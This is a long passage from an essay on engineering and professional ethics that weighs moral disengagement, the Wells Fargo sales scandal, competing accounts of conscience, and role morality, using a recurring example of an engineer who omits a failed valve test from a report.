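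*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) proposes something similar inside technology companies. Its method encourages engineering teams to notice the "script" that dominates their workplace and to widen their idea of what their role obliges them to do. This probably would not satisfy MacIntyre. He observed that some societies have approved roles for critics, such as the "Indignant Protester", whose protests follow a routine and threaten nothing. Discussions hosted by an employer could easily become just as routine and harmless. The test would be whether a team could decide that it should not build a product and act on that decision.

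### Bandura's four mechanisms

MacIntyre explains why people may lack a standpoint from which to judge their jobs, while the psychologist Albert Bandura explains how people with good standards fail to apply them. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) argues that people avoid doing wrong mostly because they would condemn themselves for it, but that this self-censure operates only when something activates it. He uses "moral disengagement" for the ways people take part in harm without feeling responsible for it, and lists eight, four of which fit technical work especially well.

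When people displace responsibility, they see what they do as somebody else's decision. Suppose a programmer ships an update with a known flaw because her director has told her that he will answer for it. The person in charge of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments took responsibility in the same way. Bandura thinks superiors rarely do this at work, since only an "obtuse" one would leave himself so exposed. Most superiors hint, and avoid asking questions whose answers they don't want to know. If her director only hints, the programmer may believe that he has accepted a responsibility that he will later deny.

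Dividing up work diffuses responsibility because each task looks harmless by itself and the people doing it concentrate on its details. Bandura's technical example is the tobacco industry. Chemists found that ammonia made the body absorb nicotine faster, biotechnology researchers engineered a plant with twice the nicotine, and advertisers aimed the product at the young. He puts the American death toll from tobacco at about 450,000 a year. The chemists and advertisers can each point to the other's role. But the example fits the theory imperfectly, because a chemist looking for a stronger nicotine "kick" could see what the work was for.

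Euphemism changes how an act looks by changing its name. In the nuclear power industry, according to Bandura, an explosion becomes an "energetic disassembly" and a reactor accident a "normal aberration". He cites an experiment in which people behaved more cruelly when the experimenters gave aggression a sanitised label. A blog post on software work, *Manufacturing Obedience*, lists newer examples, such as "exhaust" for the data that companies collect about their users. According to the post, companies supply such words before anyone acts, so the words can do more than excuse an act afterwards. Bandura also counts as euphemism sentences that leave out the person who acted. A test report, for example, can list a run as "excluded" without saying who excluded it.

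Distance from victims weakens self-censure because people find it easier to cause suffering that they can't see. Bandura's example is computer-controlled and laser-guided weapons, whose designers and operators may be very far from the people the weapons kill. In obedience experiments, people complied less as the victim's pain became more evident. People in the middle of a hierarchy find disengagement easiest, since they neither make the decision nor carry it out in front of the victim, and many engineers work in the middle. Jackall noticed the same distance among managers, who rarely meet the workers they dismiss or the customers their products injure.

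Moral judgement can narrow gradually. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. At first he thought about it when he got home, but in the end "it was just another job".

In Bandura's account, the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors and no responsibility for the harm they do. They are not "mindless extensions of others", he writes, because someone who disowned all responsibility would work only on command and be useless. They resemble Schmidt's professional, whom employers trust to fill in what the instructions leave out, and this description fits the valve engineer better than "robot" does.

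The theory is better supported as a description than as a causal explanation. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) identifies these mechanisms in the internal documents and public statements of industries whose products harm health. These sources show how companies talked, but not whether that talk eased a particular chemist's conscience or whether she had already decided to keep her salary and adopted the language later.

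### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is a well-documented case of superiors causing harm without explicitly ordering it. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into its sales practices. Its employees had opened up to 2.1 million accounts that customers had not authorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank dismissed some 5,300 people for breaking sales rules, the public broadcaster KQED reported.

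Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blames the bank's improper sales on its targets and the pressure to meet them. A law firm hired by the bank's independent directors interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents for the report. Each year the head office asked branches to sell more current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Its leaders often knew that the targets were out of reach and called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily rankings showed who was behind. In Los Angeles, branch managers had to run past a line of colleagues in fancy dress and write their sales on a whiteboard. Because an account earned full credit only if it contained money, some employees moved a customer's money into a second account that the customer might not know about. The share of new accounts with a real deposit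 fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. By 2016 it was above 95 per cent, but the bank had both slowed the growth of its targets and begun to watch sales more closely, so it is hard to tell which change helped more.

The lawyers also read 1,341 records of employees who had resigned or lost their jobs over sales abuses. Branch managers often said that their superiors had pressed them for sales, but rarely that anyone had told them to cheat. In only nine records did an employee accuse a district manager, one level up, of explicitly directing misconduct. One district manager told a new recruit to do whatever it took to meet the numbers "unless it was downright unethical". Junior staff, however, frequently said that their branch managers had directed the misconduct, so the claim in *Manufacturing Obedience* that employees "were never actually instructed to defraud customers"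 is too strong. Others described hints, and one said everyone knew what a manager meant by remarking, late in the day, that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts. The lawyers did not choose the records at random, and people accused of misconduct have reason to blame the pressure, but the pattern matches Bandura's account of how superiors approve of conduct they would not order.

Senior executives preferred to blame individuals. The bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of its branch-banking workforce each year for such violations, and its chief executive, John Stumpf, took the figure as proof that nearly everyone behaved well. The investigators answered that the 1 per cent were only the people who got caught and that the total grew every year. ESMT Berlin's *Beyond “bad apples” and “crooked executives”* offers moral disengagement as a third explanation for scandals that people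 usually blame on one or the other. The directors had their own reasons to look for causes outside the board. In the Fortune article *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) complained that the report did not reach the root causes and largely passed over the board's own role.

Wells Fargo's branch staff were not engineers. Many were inexperienced and had little training, and in most years about a third of the staff left. The case suggests that a job can make people do harm even without the long education that Schmidt and Chiodo blame or much time to absorb an outlook. It is weaker evidence that the job had narrowed their judgement, because some employees probably knew that something was wrong. They entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey unhappy customers, and one manager and her staff removed at least 192 real numbers this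 way. Many employees said they feared for their jobs.

### Blame, and the people who object

The critics argue that even if targets and rankings explain the false accounts, they do not excuse the person who opened them, and that one person's blame does not cancel another's. Wells Fargo's directors acted on something like this view when they dismissed five senior executives for cause and took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay. On this view, a junior banker who needed the wages deserves less blame than the people who set targets they knew to be impossible, but she still deserves some. Jackall's managers, who adapted to get ahead, have a weaker excuse than either J or the banker.

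The critics have a harder time explaining why some people in the same organisation object. Lisa Stevens, who ran Wells Fargo's West Coast region, argued repeatedly against the sales targets, although her own region had one of the worst records. Brady refused to cover for his chief executive. Bandura gives the example of a helicopter pilot named Thompson, who flew over the Vietnamese village of My Lai in 1968 while an American platoon was massacring about 500 people. He landed between the soldiers and a family, told his gunner to fire on the soldiers if they tried to harm the family, and helped fly about a dozen villagers to safety.

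Sometimes employment does not narrow people's moral judgement, and they suffer because they have kept it. In *A MacIntyrean account of chronic moral injury*, Abadal and Potts (2022) discuss Ian Gibbons, the director of chemistry at Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed in scandal. They say he suffered chronic moral injury, the lasting damage done to people who want to do excellent work inside a corrupt organisation, and they think it led to his death.

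One reply is that pressure makes most people more likely to go along, but a few will resist regardless, particularly if they can bear the consequences. This is sensible, and Bandura similarly argues that neither the situation nor a person's character is enough to explain what they do. But the reply reduces the good robot critique to the claim that employees find it hard to say no, which few people would dispute.

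MacIntyre's supporters have a more interesting reply, that objectors have an outside standpoint from which to judge. Thompson did not belong to the platoon. He had his own aircraft and crew, and he saw a woman with a baby looking at him for help. Stevens was senior enough to take her complaint to other senior people. But anyone can find an outside standpoint for an objector once she has objected, just as critics can find discipline in any employee who agrees with her boss. A proper test would have to predict who will object. If the reply is right, engineers who belong to an active professional society, or who regularly meet the people who use what they make, should object more often than colleagues with the same training and the same boss. MacIntyre offers no comparison of this kind.

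On this argument, the valve engineer had two standards for reporting the failed run and used the one that applied at work. She would have reported the run in a journal article, but in a customer's report the company decides what counts, and each of Bandura's mechanisms makes that easier to accept. Her manager has made the decision, and other people will approve the report and sell the valve. Calling the rig "probably faulty" plays down the fact that nobody has inspected it, and the boiler rooms are far away. If the argument is right, her answer should change with her role. Asked that evening, as a parent with the same valve on the boiler at home, whether a manufacturer should mention one failure in twelve, she would readily say yes. If she said no there too, she probably does believe that the rig was at fault.

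A simpler possible explanation, given the manager's request, is that she did not want to annoy him. MacIntyre would not excuse her under either explanation, and unlike J, who never looked inside the wagons, she watched the valve stick.

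## The case for conscience: noticing, judging and refusing

Defenders of conscience in professional life can accept much of what Mills, Schmidt and Jackall describe, including that exams, salaries and bosses push people towards compliance. But they hold that professional ethics ultimately depends on a capacity within the person, and that a code of ethics is little use to someone who lacks it. Bendik-Keymer (2012) explains in *Do You Have a Conscience?* that, for much of the history of philosophy, "conscience" was the name for what keeps people in touch with moral principles while they make particular decisions.

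This capacity has three parts. A person has to notice that something may be wrong, judge whether it is, and act on that judgement. Any one of these can fail while the others work, and an outsider who sees only the valve report could not tell which one failed.

### Three ways to lose a test run

An engineer can fail to notice that she is making a moral choice. When one of her twelve valve tests, run on a rig her manager distrusts, doesn't match the others, she leaves it out as she would correct a typing error. She understands valves well, but it hasn't occurred to her that a customer would take "eleven out of eleven" for the whole record.

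She can also notice this and judge badly. She stops at the row, thinks about the customer, and decides that leaving the row out is acceptable because her manager has more experience, or because one odd result would only alarm people who can't interpret it. She believes this, although neither reason establishes whether the rig was faulty.

Or she judges correctly but doesn't act on her judgment. She knows the run belongs in the report, but she imagines the conversation with her manager and deletes the run.

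Each failure needs a different remedy. Someone who didn't notice may only need to meet a customer, someone who judged badly needs an argument, and someone who was afraid needs courage or a safer job. The critics' explanations also apply to different parts of conscience. Schmidt's ideological discipline would mostly make people notice less, Bandura's euphemisms distort their judgement, and the fear that Wells Fargo's branch staff described stops them from acting. An employee who is only afraid has lost the least, because she would report the run if it were safe.

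The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* similarly distinguishes conscience as a source of moral beliefs, as a motive for acting on them and as a way of assessing oneself. It cites research suggesting that psychopaths often have normal moral beliefs but do not feel the guilt that would connect those beliefs to their conduct.

People who notice well may never have to refuse anything. In *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics*, Pritchard (2024) recalls interviewing engineers about ethics in their everyday work. The engineers talked almost entirely about pressure to do wrong, until he and a colleague visited a small Denver firm that designed safety belts for window washers. The belts easily met the legal standard, but the head engineer knew that washers took them off when nobody was looking. He worked unpaid evenings and weekends to design a better belt that would let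 them move the scaffolding faster. Nobody had asked him to do anything wrong, and an engineer who thought of ethics as a list of prohibitions would have seen no reason to improve the belt.

Judging can be hard even when everyone is honest. For more than 35 years Pritchard taught a case in which a young engineer can pay for new traffic signals at either a city crossing or a rural one. Most students choose the city, where the signals should save one life a year, compared with one every two years at the rural crossing. But the rural crossing has a quarter of the traffic and half the deaths, so each driver there faces about twice the risk, and rural drivers pay taxes too. Pritchard adds that the engineer had already made an ethical choice by considering only safety projects when he could have filled potholes.

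### Hill's four conceptions

Whether the valve engineer has a duty to refuse depends partly on what a conscience is. The philosopher Thomas Hill compares four answers in "Four Conceptions of Conscience", a chapter in Shapiro and Adams's collection *Integrity and Conscience* (1998). All four describe conscience as a sense that one has done wrong or is planning to, which influences people without fully controlling them. People who ignore it tend to feel uncomfortable and think less of themselves.

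In the popular religious conception, God gives each person an inner voice that reliably identifies wrong acts. If that voice tells the engineer to keep the row, she has a very strong reason to refuse. But people can mistake fear, wishful thinking or the remembered views of old teachers for the voice. Hill compares the voice to an intuition that detects dishonest job applicants. A recruiter with this intuition would still need to check applicants' records to be sure he was feeling it and not something else. The believer likewise has to check the voice against the ordinary reasons about the customer and the rig, and her decision ends up resting mostly on those reasons.

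Extreme cultural relativism treats conscience as only the discomfort of breaking norms absorbed from one's surroundings, and holds that no norms are truer than others. Hill points out that somebody who believes this should stifle her conscience whenever the rewards outweigh the discomfort, so the view can't support a duty to refuse. It also suits the good robot critique, because an engineer who had spent ten years absorbing her company's norms would feel this discomfort when she put the failed run back. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty for helping Jim escape from slavery because he grew up among people who regarded a runaway slave as somebody's lost property. Hill accepts that upbringing shapes conscience, but denies that this proves the relativist's further claim that no moral judgement is better justified than another.

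Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century Anglican bishop, thought that conscience was reflective judgement, the conclusion a person reaches when she thinks calmly about her situation. It has authority over her other motives because it is her own best reasoning. This view supports a duty to refuse and explains why an order can't cancel that duty, because a superior has authority over an engineer only if she concludes, on reflection, that she ought to do as he says. Butler also argued that conscience and reasonable self-interest always recommend the same thing, which Hill finds more inspiring than convincing. Engineers have lost their jobs for reporting problems, which probably counts against Butler's claim.

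Immanuel Kant gave conscience a narrower task. A person uses reason to work out what is right, and her conscience is an inner judge of whether she acted against her own moral judgement or took too little care in forming it. A clear conscience therefore shows that she is blameless, though she may still have been wrong. Hill's example is someone on a firing range who mistakes a lost hiker for a moving target. If he took proper care, his conscience can acquit him even though he made a terrible mistake.

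The charge of carelessness fits the valve report better than anything in the other three conceptions. Even if an inspection later shows that the rig was broken and the failed run was meaningless, on Kant's account the engineer is still guilty, because she removed the run without checking. Kant required people to be sure that an act is not wrong before they do it. Taken literally, this would stop most engineering, which relies on probabilities, but Hill reads it as a duty of due care, and a day spent inspecting the rig would probably satisfy it. Until the rig is inspected, she has a duty to refuse to remove the run, whoever turns out to be right about the rig.

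Hill prefers Kant's conception, though he doubts Kant's belief that everyone has such a conscience. Elizabeth Kiss, replying to him in the same volume, thinks that conscience is above all the capacity to empathise, and that it fails because of limited empathy rather than a lack of self-scrutiny. Her account explains failures of noticing better than Kant's does, since an engineer can examine her own conduct scrupulously without ever picturing the boiler room. It is less helpful when an engineer pictures the boiler room vividly but still doesn't know whether the rig was broken.

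### Arendt and Fromm on people who stop asking

The political theorist Hannah Arendt reported on the 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. She found him thoughtless, not stupid or monstrous. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking and Transcendence* (2014), this led her to ask whether thinking is connected to telling right from wrong. In *The Life of the Mind*, Arendt called it a sad truth that people who never decided to be good or wicked do most of the harm. If thinking protects people from doing such harm, she reasoned, the activity itself must protect them, whatever they are thinking about.

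Drawing on Socrates, she describes thinking as a conversation people have with themselves. Each person becomes a "two-in-one" who asks questions and has to answer them. People can walk away from anyone else who disapproves of them, but not from themselves, so someone who does something terrible has to live with the person who did it. Someone who never starts this conversation doesn't have to face themselves and may do almost anything.

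Thinking in this sense has little to do with expertise, since a person can solve 5,000 exercises without it and someone with no schooling can do plenty of it. Formosa notes in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises* that Arendt had already described thoughtlessness as a mass phenomenon before the trial, in *The Human Condition*, and connected it with a society of "jobholders".

Arendt relied on thinking rather than on an inner law because a conscience that only repeats the surrounding rules will change when they do. In a passage that Goldsworthy reproduces in *Eichmann in Jerusalem & Responsibility and Judgement*, she observed that the law of Hitler's country demanded that the voice of conscience tell everybody to kill. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she argued that the people who refused to take part had asked themselves whether they could go on living with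 themselves. She also objected to calling what adults do in politics "obedience". She thought that a child obeys, while an adult who carries out an order supports whoever gave it and should have to explain why.

Eichmann may have been a poor example. The historian Bettina Stangneth later used his writings and interviews from Argentina to show that he was a committed Nazi who had thought a good deal about what he was doing. This weakens the portrait of him more than the argument that thinking guards against wrongdoing. But that argument has its own difficulty, because people are good at justifying themselves. When the engineer asks herself why she dropped the run, she can answer that the rig was faulty and stop there. Thinking protects her only if she also asks how she knows it was faulty.

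The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm drew a harsher lesson from Eichmann in a 1963 essay, which circulates as *Obedience as a psychological and moral problem*. He called Eichmann a symbol of "the organization man" and said that we can all see ourselves in him. The organisation man has lost the capacity to disobey and "is not even aware of the fact that he obeys". Fromm explained this by distinguishing two kinds of conscience. The authoritarian conscience is the internalised voice of an authority that a person is eager to please and afraid of displeasing. Because she believes that she is following her own principles, this conscience is far more effective than a boss standing behind her. The humanistic conscience is an intuitive knowledge of what is human and inhuman. Fromm thought that everyone has it and that obedience weakens it.

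Erich Fromm didn't think all obedience was bad. He said that a man who can only disobey is a rebel who acts out of anger or resentment rather than principle. A student can follow a good teacher without submitting to him because, unlike a slave and a slave owner, they want the same thing. By this test, the manager's authority over the report is sound as long as he wants an accurate report, and becomes doubtful once he mainly wants the sale.

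Fromm gives the engineer no obvious way to tell which conscience she is hearing, because the authoritarian one feels like her own. An intuition about what is inhuman may identify a death camp, but it is too imprecise to settle how much one stuck valve in twelve matters. His account of disobedience is more useful to her. In a passage in Fromm Online's *Erich Fromm Glossary*, he describes it as a way for people to affirm that they can look for themselves, report what is there and decline to report what isn't. The engineer saw the valve stick but left it out of her report, which depends on a fault in the rig that nobody has seen.

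### Luban on deferring to a role

Fromm's employee doesn't know that he is obeying, but the legal philosopher David Luban writes about professionals who know they are obeying and think their role relieves them of responsibility for what they do. In *The Inevitability of Conscience*, Luban (2008) replies to critics who want lawyers to be guided by the values of the legal system and to give less weight to their own consciences.

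He starts from what he calls modest assumptions. Each person is distinct from the groups and roles she belongs to, and she ultimately makes her own decisions. She can also step back from her commitments and ask whether to keep them, as people do when they quit political parties, lose their religion or become conscientious objectors on the battlefield. Because a professional can step back from her role, continuing to follow its rules is also a choice. If she defers to the role, she has judged that deferring is right, and she is as responsible for that judgement as for any other.

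Luban makes a similar point about free will. A man who is deciding whether to do his laundry, and announces that he will wait for the laws of physics to determine what he does, has found a bizarre way of deciding not to do it now. In the same way, an engineer who says she will leave the question of the failed run to her manager has already decided what to do.

Luban borrows a second illustration from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. A batter in a sandlot baseball game hits a home run through a neighbour's window. The rules of baseball are complete in themselves and don't mention windows, but the batter still owes the neighbour for the glass. Applbaum invents a game called "acidball", which has all the rules of baseball and one more, that playing it dissolves the players' ordinary obligations. People can't dissolve their obligations just by agreeing to play such a game, and Luban thinks professions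 can't dissolve their members' obligations this way either.

This argument shows that the engineer is responsible for deferring, but not that she was wrong to defer. She might conclude, after thinking it over, that her manager usually knows more about test rigs and that she should generally trust him. Luban allows for this. He thinks there is a presumption in favor of following professional duties, because other people rely on professionals to do so, and that only serious moral reasons can override it. He also suspects that the great majority of legal work raises no conflict between the lawyer's role and ordinary morality. His opponents can therefore accept that people cannot avoid using their conscience, and argue that those who use it well will nearly always conclude that they should do their jobs.

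The argument also doesn't reach as far as its title suggests, because people are not always aware of a choice, even if they are inevitably responsible for it. Luban pictures a professional who sees two options and picks one, but an engineer who clears the run away as if it were a typing error never sees the second option. MacIntyre's argument that people can be to blame for what they have trained themselves not to ask covers her case better.

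### Davis on thinking like an engineer

Luban's professional consults her own moral views, whereas the philosopher Michael Davis thinks an engineer should mostly rely on the standards that engineers share. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) begins with Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol. In January 1986, on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, Lund opposed launching. His boss then asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and he approved the launch. All seven astronauts died. Lund had the technical knowledge throughout, so thinking like an engineer must involve more than technical knowledge. Luegenbiehl and Davis look for what else it involves in the profession's code of ethics.

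Luegenbiehl and Davis ask why an engineer should care what an engineering society thinks about morals, when philosophers and clergy seem to be the experts. They prefer to think of a code as a "contract between professionals", who can serve a shared ideal better by cooperating. For engineers, that ideal might be the efficient design, construction and maintenance of safe and useful objects. They find two other explanations less convincing. If engineers adopted codes merely to look like doctors and lawyers, it wouldn't matter much what the codes said. If codes were a bargain with society in exchange for income and prestige, it would be hard to explain why the early ones said so much about how engineers should treat one another.

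In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, first published in 1991, Davis (2009) uses this idea to explain why private conviction is not enough. If the valve engineer says only that she personally can't omit the run, her manager can treat this as a quirk and give the report to someone who will. If she objects as an engineer, she is telling him that any engineer he asks ought to give the same answer. The shared standard protects every engineer from pressure to cut corners, so an engineer who benefits from it but ignores it when it is inconvenient takes advantage of her colleagues. On this view, following her conscience is largely about treating them fairly. She doesn't need a moral theory to decide about the failed run, because the code already tells engineers to report all relevant information.

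This means she relies much less on her own judgement, but the standards are only as good as the people who wrote them. The 1912 code of the American electrical engineers required them to treat the client's or employer's interest as their first professional obligation. Their duty to the public was mostly to educate it. The same code let an engineer take payments from suppliers if the client consented, while the civil engineers' code forbade such payments. Critics attacked these codes almost at once, so they must have relied on some judgement that did not come from the codes.

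Codes also depend on conscience for their force. Luegenbiehl and Davis say that American engineering societies generally don't enforce them, and that most engineers have no licence to lose. An engineer who breaks her code faces little besides pangs of conscience and the bad opinion of people who know. The designer of the window washers' belts also did more than any code required. Davis's view works best as an account of where an engineer should look for guidance when she judges. She still has to notice the moral question, and to act on her answer when her boss wants a different one.

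### Objecting, refusing, resigning and whistleblowing

An engineer who objects tells her manager, perhaps in writing, that the run belongs in the report, but she may then do as he asks. One who refuses won't write the report without the run, says why, and keeps her job if she can. Calling in sick would also keep her out of it, but conscientious refusal has to be open so that the manager can answer her reasons or show her that she is mistaken. Resigning ends her part in the company's good work as well as its bad, and a colleague may still send out the eleven-run report. Whistleblowing targets the report rather than her part in it, so someone who never worked on the valve could do it.

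Objecting, refusing, whistleblowing and resigning call for different degrees of confidence. She needs only a doubt to object, since being wrong will lead only to an awkward conversation. She must judge that the task is wrong for her to do before she refuses it. If she blows the whistle, she accuses other people and may reveal confidential information, so she needs evidence that would persuade a stranger. She may need no evidence to resign, but if she doesn't explain why, her resignation won't alert anyone to the valve.

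*Options for Action When an Engineering Ethics Threshold Is Reached*, from a textbook on engineering in industry, recommends replacing the word "whistleblower" with "conscience". Its best-known example of an "employee conscience" is Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, who wrote two letters to its chairman about the debts that the company was hiding. She never made the letters public herself, though investigators later relied on them. The proposed word is kinder but less exact, because people who object or refuse also act on conscience, and some who report wrongdoing want revenge. The chapter advises engineers to exhaust the normal channels first, keep factual records, and consult colleagues even if they won't join in. Consulting colleagues also checks the engineer's own judgement, because one of them may know something the engineer doesn't.

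People facing a real choice can also take half-measures. The legal scholar Susan Carle raised this with Luban using Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. She asked whether it is better to walk out, to stay and argue, to stay and only pretend to turn the dial, or to turn it a little. Luban admitted he couldn't answer in the abstract. He suggested studying the international criminal courts, which have had to judge the guilt of people at every level of an organisation. In the valve report, turning the dial a little might mean mentioning the failed run in an appendix that the customer is unlikely to read.

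### Mistaken, self-regarding and conflicting consciences

CBHD's *Why Is It Wrong to Violate My Conscience?* points out that a conscience can go wrong because a person holds bad values or because she applies good ones badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares conscience to "an empty box" that can hold any moral content. Conscience leads some doctors to refuse to perform abortions and others to perform them. Sincerity is therefore no evidence that a refusal is right, and an engineer who says only that her conscience forbids something gives her manager no reasons to assess.

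Luban replies that everyone else is fallible too. Other people's disagreement should make a professional question her views, but after that, her only alternative to acting on her own beliefs is to act on somebody else's, which may be just as wrong. He once served as foreman of a jury in a rape trial that depended on one person's word against another's. The jurors deliberated for six hours, hated having to decide without certainty, and convicted. He also used to argue that defence lawyers should not brutally cross-examine the woman in a certain kind of date-rape case. In two decades he never met a lawyer who agreed with him, not even a feminist prosecutor, which made him suspect that he was wrong, and a critic's arguments then persuaded him that he was.

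This reply works better for disagreements about values than for disagreements about facts. A client's moral certainty is no better than his lawyer's, but a manager may know more about a test rig than the engineer does. If the manager had opened the rig and found a cracked seal, the engineer should believe him over her own hunch. But so far he has only offered a guess of his own.

Another complaint is that people who refuse care more about keeping their own hands clean than about anyone in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that doctors who claim conscientious objection usually don't try to stop other doctors from doing the procedure. Arendt's argument is especially open to this complaint because it depends on whether a person can live with herself. Arendt saw the tension, and Berkowitz explains in *Our Concern With Ourselves* that she considered courage the first virtue of politics and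 thought it meant caring more about the world than about the self.

The complaint is true of some refusals. One way to check is to ask whether the engineer would still want the customer to know if a colleague deleted the row instead. If she would be content with the deletion, she was protecting herself rather than the customer. But even a self-regarding refusal can help other people. Luban cites a version of Milgram's experiment in which far fewer participants carried on after a partner had refused. Wanting to remain honest is also hardly a vice, and Symons (2022), in *Why Conscience Matters*, treats this commitment to moral integrity as what conscience is about.

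The last objection is that colleagues' consciences conflict. Katherine Kruse, one of Luban's critics, describes a lesbian couple who ask for help with an adoption from a lawyer who strongly disapproves of same-sex parenting. Luban accepts that this is a real clash of moral beliefs but thinks such clashes are rarer than they look. More often, he thinks, both sides know that a tactic is shabby, and one of them doesn't want scruples to get in the way of winning. He adds that although people disagree widely about the good life, they hardly disagree at all about the great evils, such as pain, imprisonment and the loss of one's family.

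Agreement about great evils is less help to engineers, who mostly disagree about risks. Two honest colleagues who both want nobody hurt might still differ over the failed run. One might think customers are entitled to see it, and the other that publishing a rig fault would mislead them about a sound valve. Hill's Kantian answer is that each should listen to the other's reasons and then follow her own best judgement. That works if they write separate reports, but not if both have to sign the same one. Davis has the better answer here, because a shared standard lets people work together without settling every moral difference. The code requires both engineers to include all relevant information, and both can sign a report that gives the twelfth run and the doubt about the rig.

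## The case for doing the job one is given

Defenders of role morality think much of working life should follow shared standards, like the one that lets two engineers who disagree about a risk sign the same report. They argue that when honest people disagree about what is right, a worker can do lawful work well and keep her own moral judgement out of it without abandoning ethics, because she is respecting decisions that other people had a right to make.

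### Florman on who should decide

Samuel Florman, an American construction engineer, began defending his profession in the 1970s, when critics accused engineers of bringing civilisation close to ruin. In *Sampler*, a selection of passages from his books, he says he wants engineers to be moral and young engineers to be idealistic. But he thought the profession's main failing had been to forget how complex life is. For a century engineers had trusted in "efficiency" and "progress" without much thought, and he feared they would now trust in "social responsibility" the same way.

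That slogan implies that engineers are in charge. Florman replied that engineers make no laws, have no money of their own to spend and have no voice in the media, and he called the technocratic elite a myth. On this view, voters, legislators, courts and buyers should decide what society builds. An engineer who withholds her skills from lawful projects she dislikes takes a little of the public's power for herself.

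The same reasoning extends to clients. If engineers worked only for causes they approved of, an unpopular but lawful business such as a casino or an abattoir would have fewer engineers to choose from, and its buildings would be less safe for the people inside. Every legitimate client therefore has a claim to competent engineering, much as every defendant has a claim to a lawyer, although a defendant facing prison has more at stake.

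Florman applied the argument to safety too. Engineers can easily design extra safety features, he wrote, but the features cost money. Their work would be simpler if the public told them to put safety first whatever the price, but it does not. This view is in some tension with the engineering codes, which make public safety paramount, though presumably not at unlimited cost. Florman also distrusted relying on individual bravery for safety. "A system that relies upon heroism is neither stable nor efficient," he wrote, although he accepted that society would always need some courageous technologists.

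Kirkus Reviews (1975) found much of this reasonable but objected that Florman ignored a well-paid profession devoted to influencing what the public wants. "The public chose it" is a weaker defence if a company's advertising creates the demand that its engineers then serve. The valve report raises a more basic problem, because buyers can decide how much risk to accept only if somebody tells them about it. By deleting the failed run, the engineer makes a choice for the customer that Florman thought engineers should leave to others.

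### Why a lawyer might set her own morals aside

Lawyers have argued about this more thoroughly than engineers have, because their job so plainly involves helping people they think are in the wrong. Luban and Wendel (2017), who are long-standing opponents, tell the history together in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*. Luban defends conscience, while W. Bradley Wendel, a law professor at Cornell, thinks lawyers should keep to the law. In the 1970s, philosophers attacked what they called the standard conception of the lawyer, in which she pursues her client's lawful aims zealously, takes no view on whether they are moral, and bears no blame for the harm that results. The critics asked whether such a person could be good. From about 2000, Wendel, the Canadian legal scholar Alice Woolley and others replied that this was the wrong question, because lawyers are part of the system through which people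 who disagree govern themselves.

Their argument starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to live, and that thinking harder does not end the disagreement. Luban and Wendel give an example similar to the valve case. People hold a range of sensible views about how much manufacturers owe their customers, but manufacturers and customers both need to know where they stand, or companies will make fewer useful products. So a society sets up a procedure for making laws, and people abide by the result, the "institutional settlement", even where they would have chosen differently. A lawyer may occasionally turn down a client on moral grounds, but if she makes a habit of it, she imposes her own morality on people who were entitled to rely on the settlement.

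The settlement gives her what legal philosophers call an exclusionary reason, a reason to leave certain other reasons out of her deliberations. MacIntyre's examiner acts on a reason of this kind when he gives the prize to the best candidate without considering the candidate's arrogance. *The Role of Attorney Conscience* sets out a blunter version by the legal scholar Stephen Pepper. He argues that legislatures, courts and agencies answer to the public in ways that a private lawyer does not, so lawyers who police lawful conduct according to their own moral views amount to an "oligarchy of lawyers". If the conduct were bad enough, he argues, it would be illegal. This last step is the weakest, particularly for engineers, because lawmakers often take years to catch up with a new product, and the companies that make it lobby them in the meantime.

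Woolley and Wendel also asked what kind of person each theory of legal ethics requires. Luban (2010), in *How Must a Lawyer Be?*, reports their three tests: whether such a person would function in a real workplace, whether she could realistically exist, and whether anyone should want to be like her. They thought Luban's lawyer was too moralistic and individualist, and wondered whether theories like his were like wanting basketball players who are 12 feet tall. Their own ideal lawyer is a citizen first and a moralist second. She knows the rules of her profession thoroughly and obeys them against her own convictions if she has to. Luban and Wendel compare her to an emergency doctor, who could not work if she were constantly anguished over her patients.

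Luban answered that a moral demand is not mistaken just because it is hard to meet. Most people find it extremely hard to defy an authority to his face, and any morality worth having sometimes requires them to do so. He is right about the rare destructive order. But the emergency doctor has a point about ordinary days, when a professional handles forty small tasks and could not finish them if she stopped to weigh the justice of each.

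In *Pluralism, Polarization, and the Common Good*, Wendel (2021) uses the aftermath of the 2020 American presidential election to argue that lawyers' duty is to the law rather than to the common good. Law firms with Republican leanings declined to help Donald Trump attack the result, and his attorney general, William Barr, refused to try to overturn it. If those lawyers had believed their duty was to serve the common good, they would have had to argue with an administration that said it was serving the common good too. Lawyers who keep to the law can refuse together even if they disagree about everything else. Wendel claims only that respect for the law was "arguably" what moved the firms, and they also had reputations to protect. In *Misplaced Fidelity*, a review of Wendel's book on the subject, Luban objects that this approach is too complacent about American institutions.

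How well this defence works for engineers depends on which kind of lawyer they resemble. In court, an opponent argues the other side and a judge decides, so a one-sided lawyer does limited damage. A lawyer who gives advice has no opponent, and Wendel holds her to a much stricter standard. She must be faithful to the law rather than to the client's wishes, and give a candid opinion even if it ends the deal. Wendel quotes a description of the accounting at Enron, in which a company has a dog but needs a duck. It paints the dog's feet yellow and its fur white and glues on an orange beak, and the accountants agree that it meets the rules for a duck.

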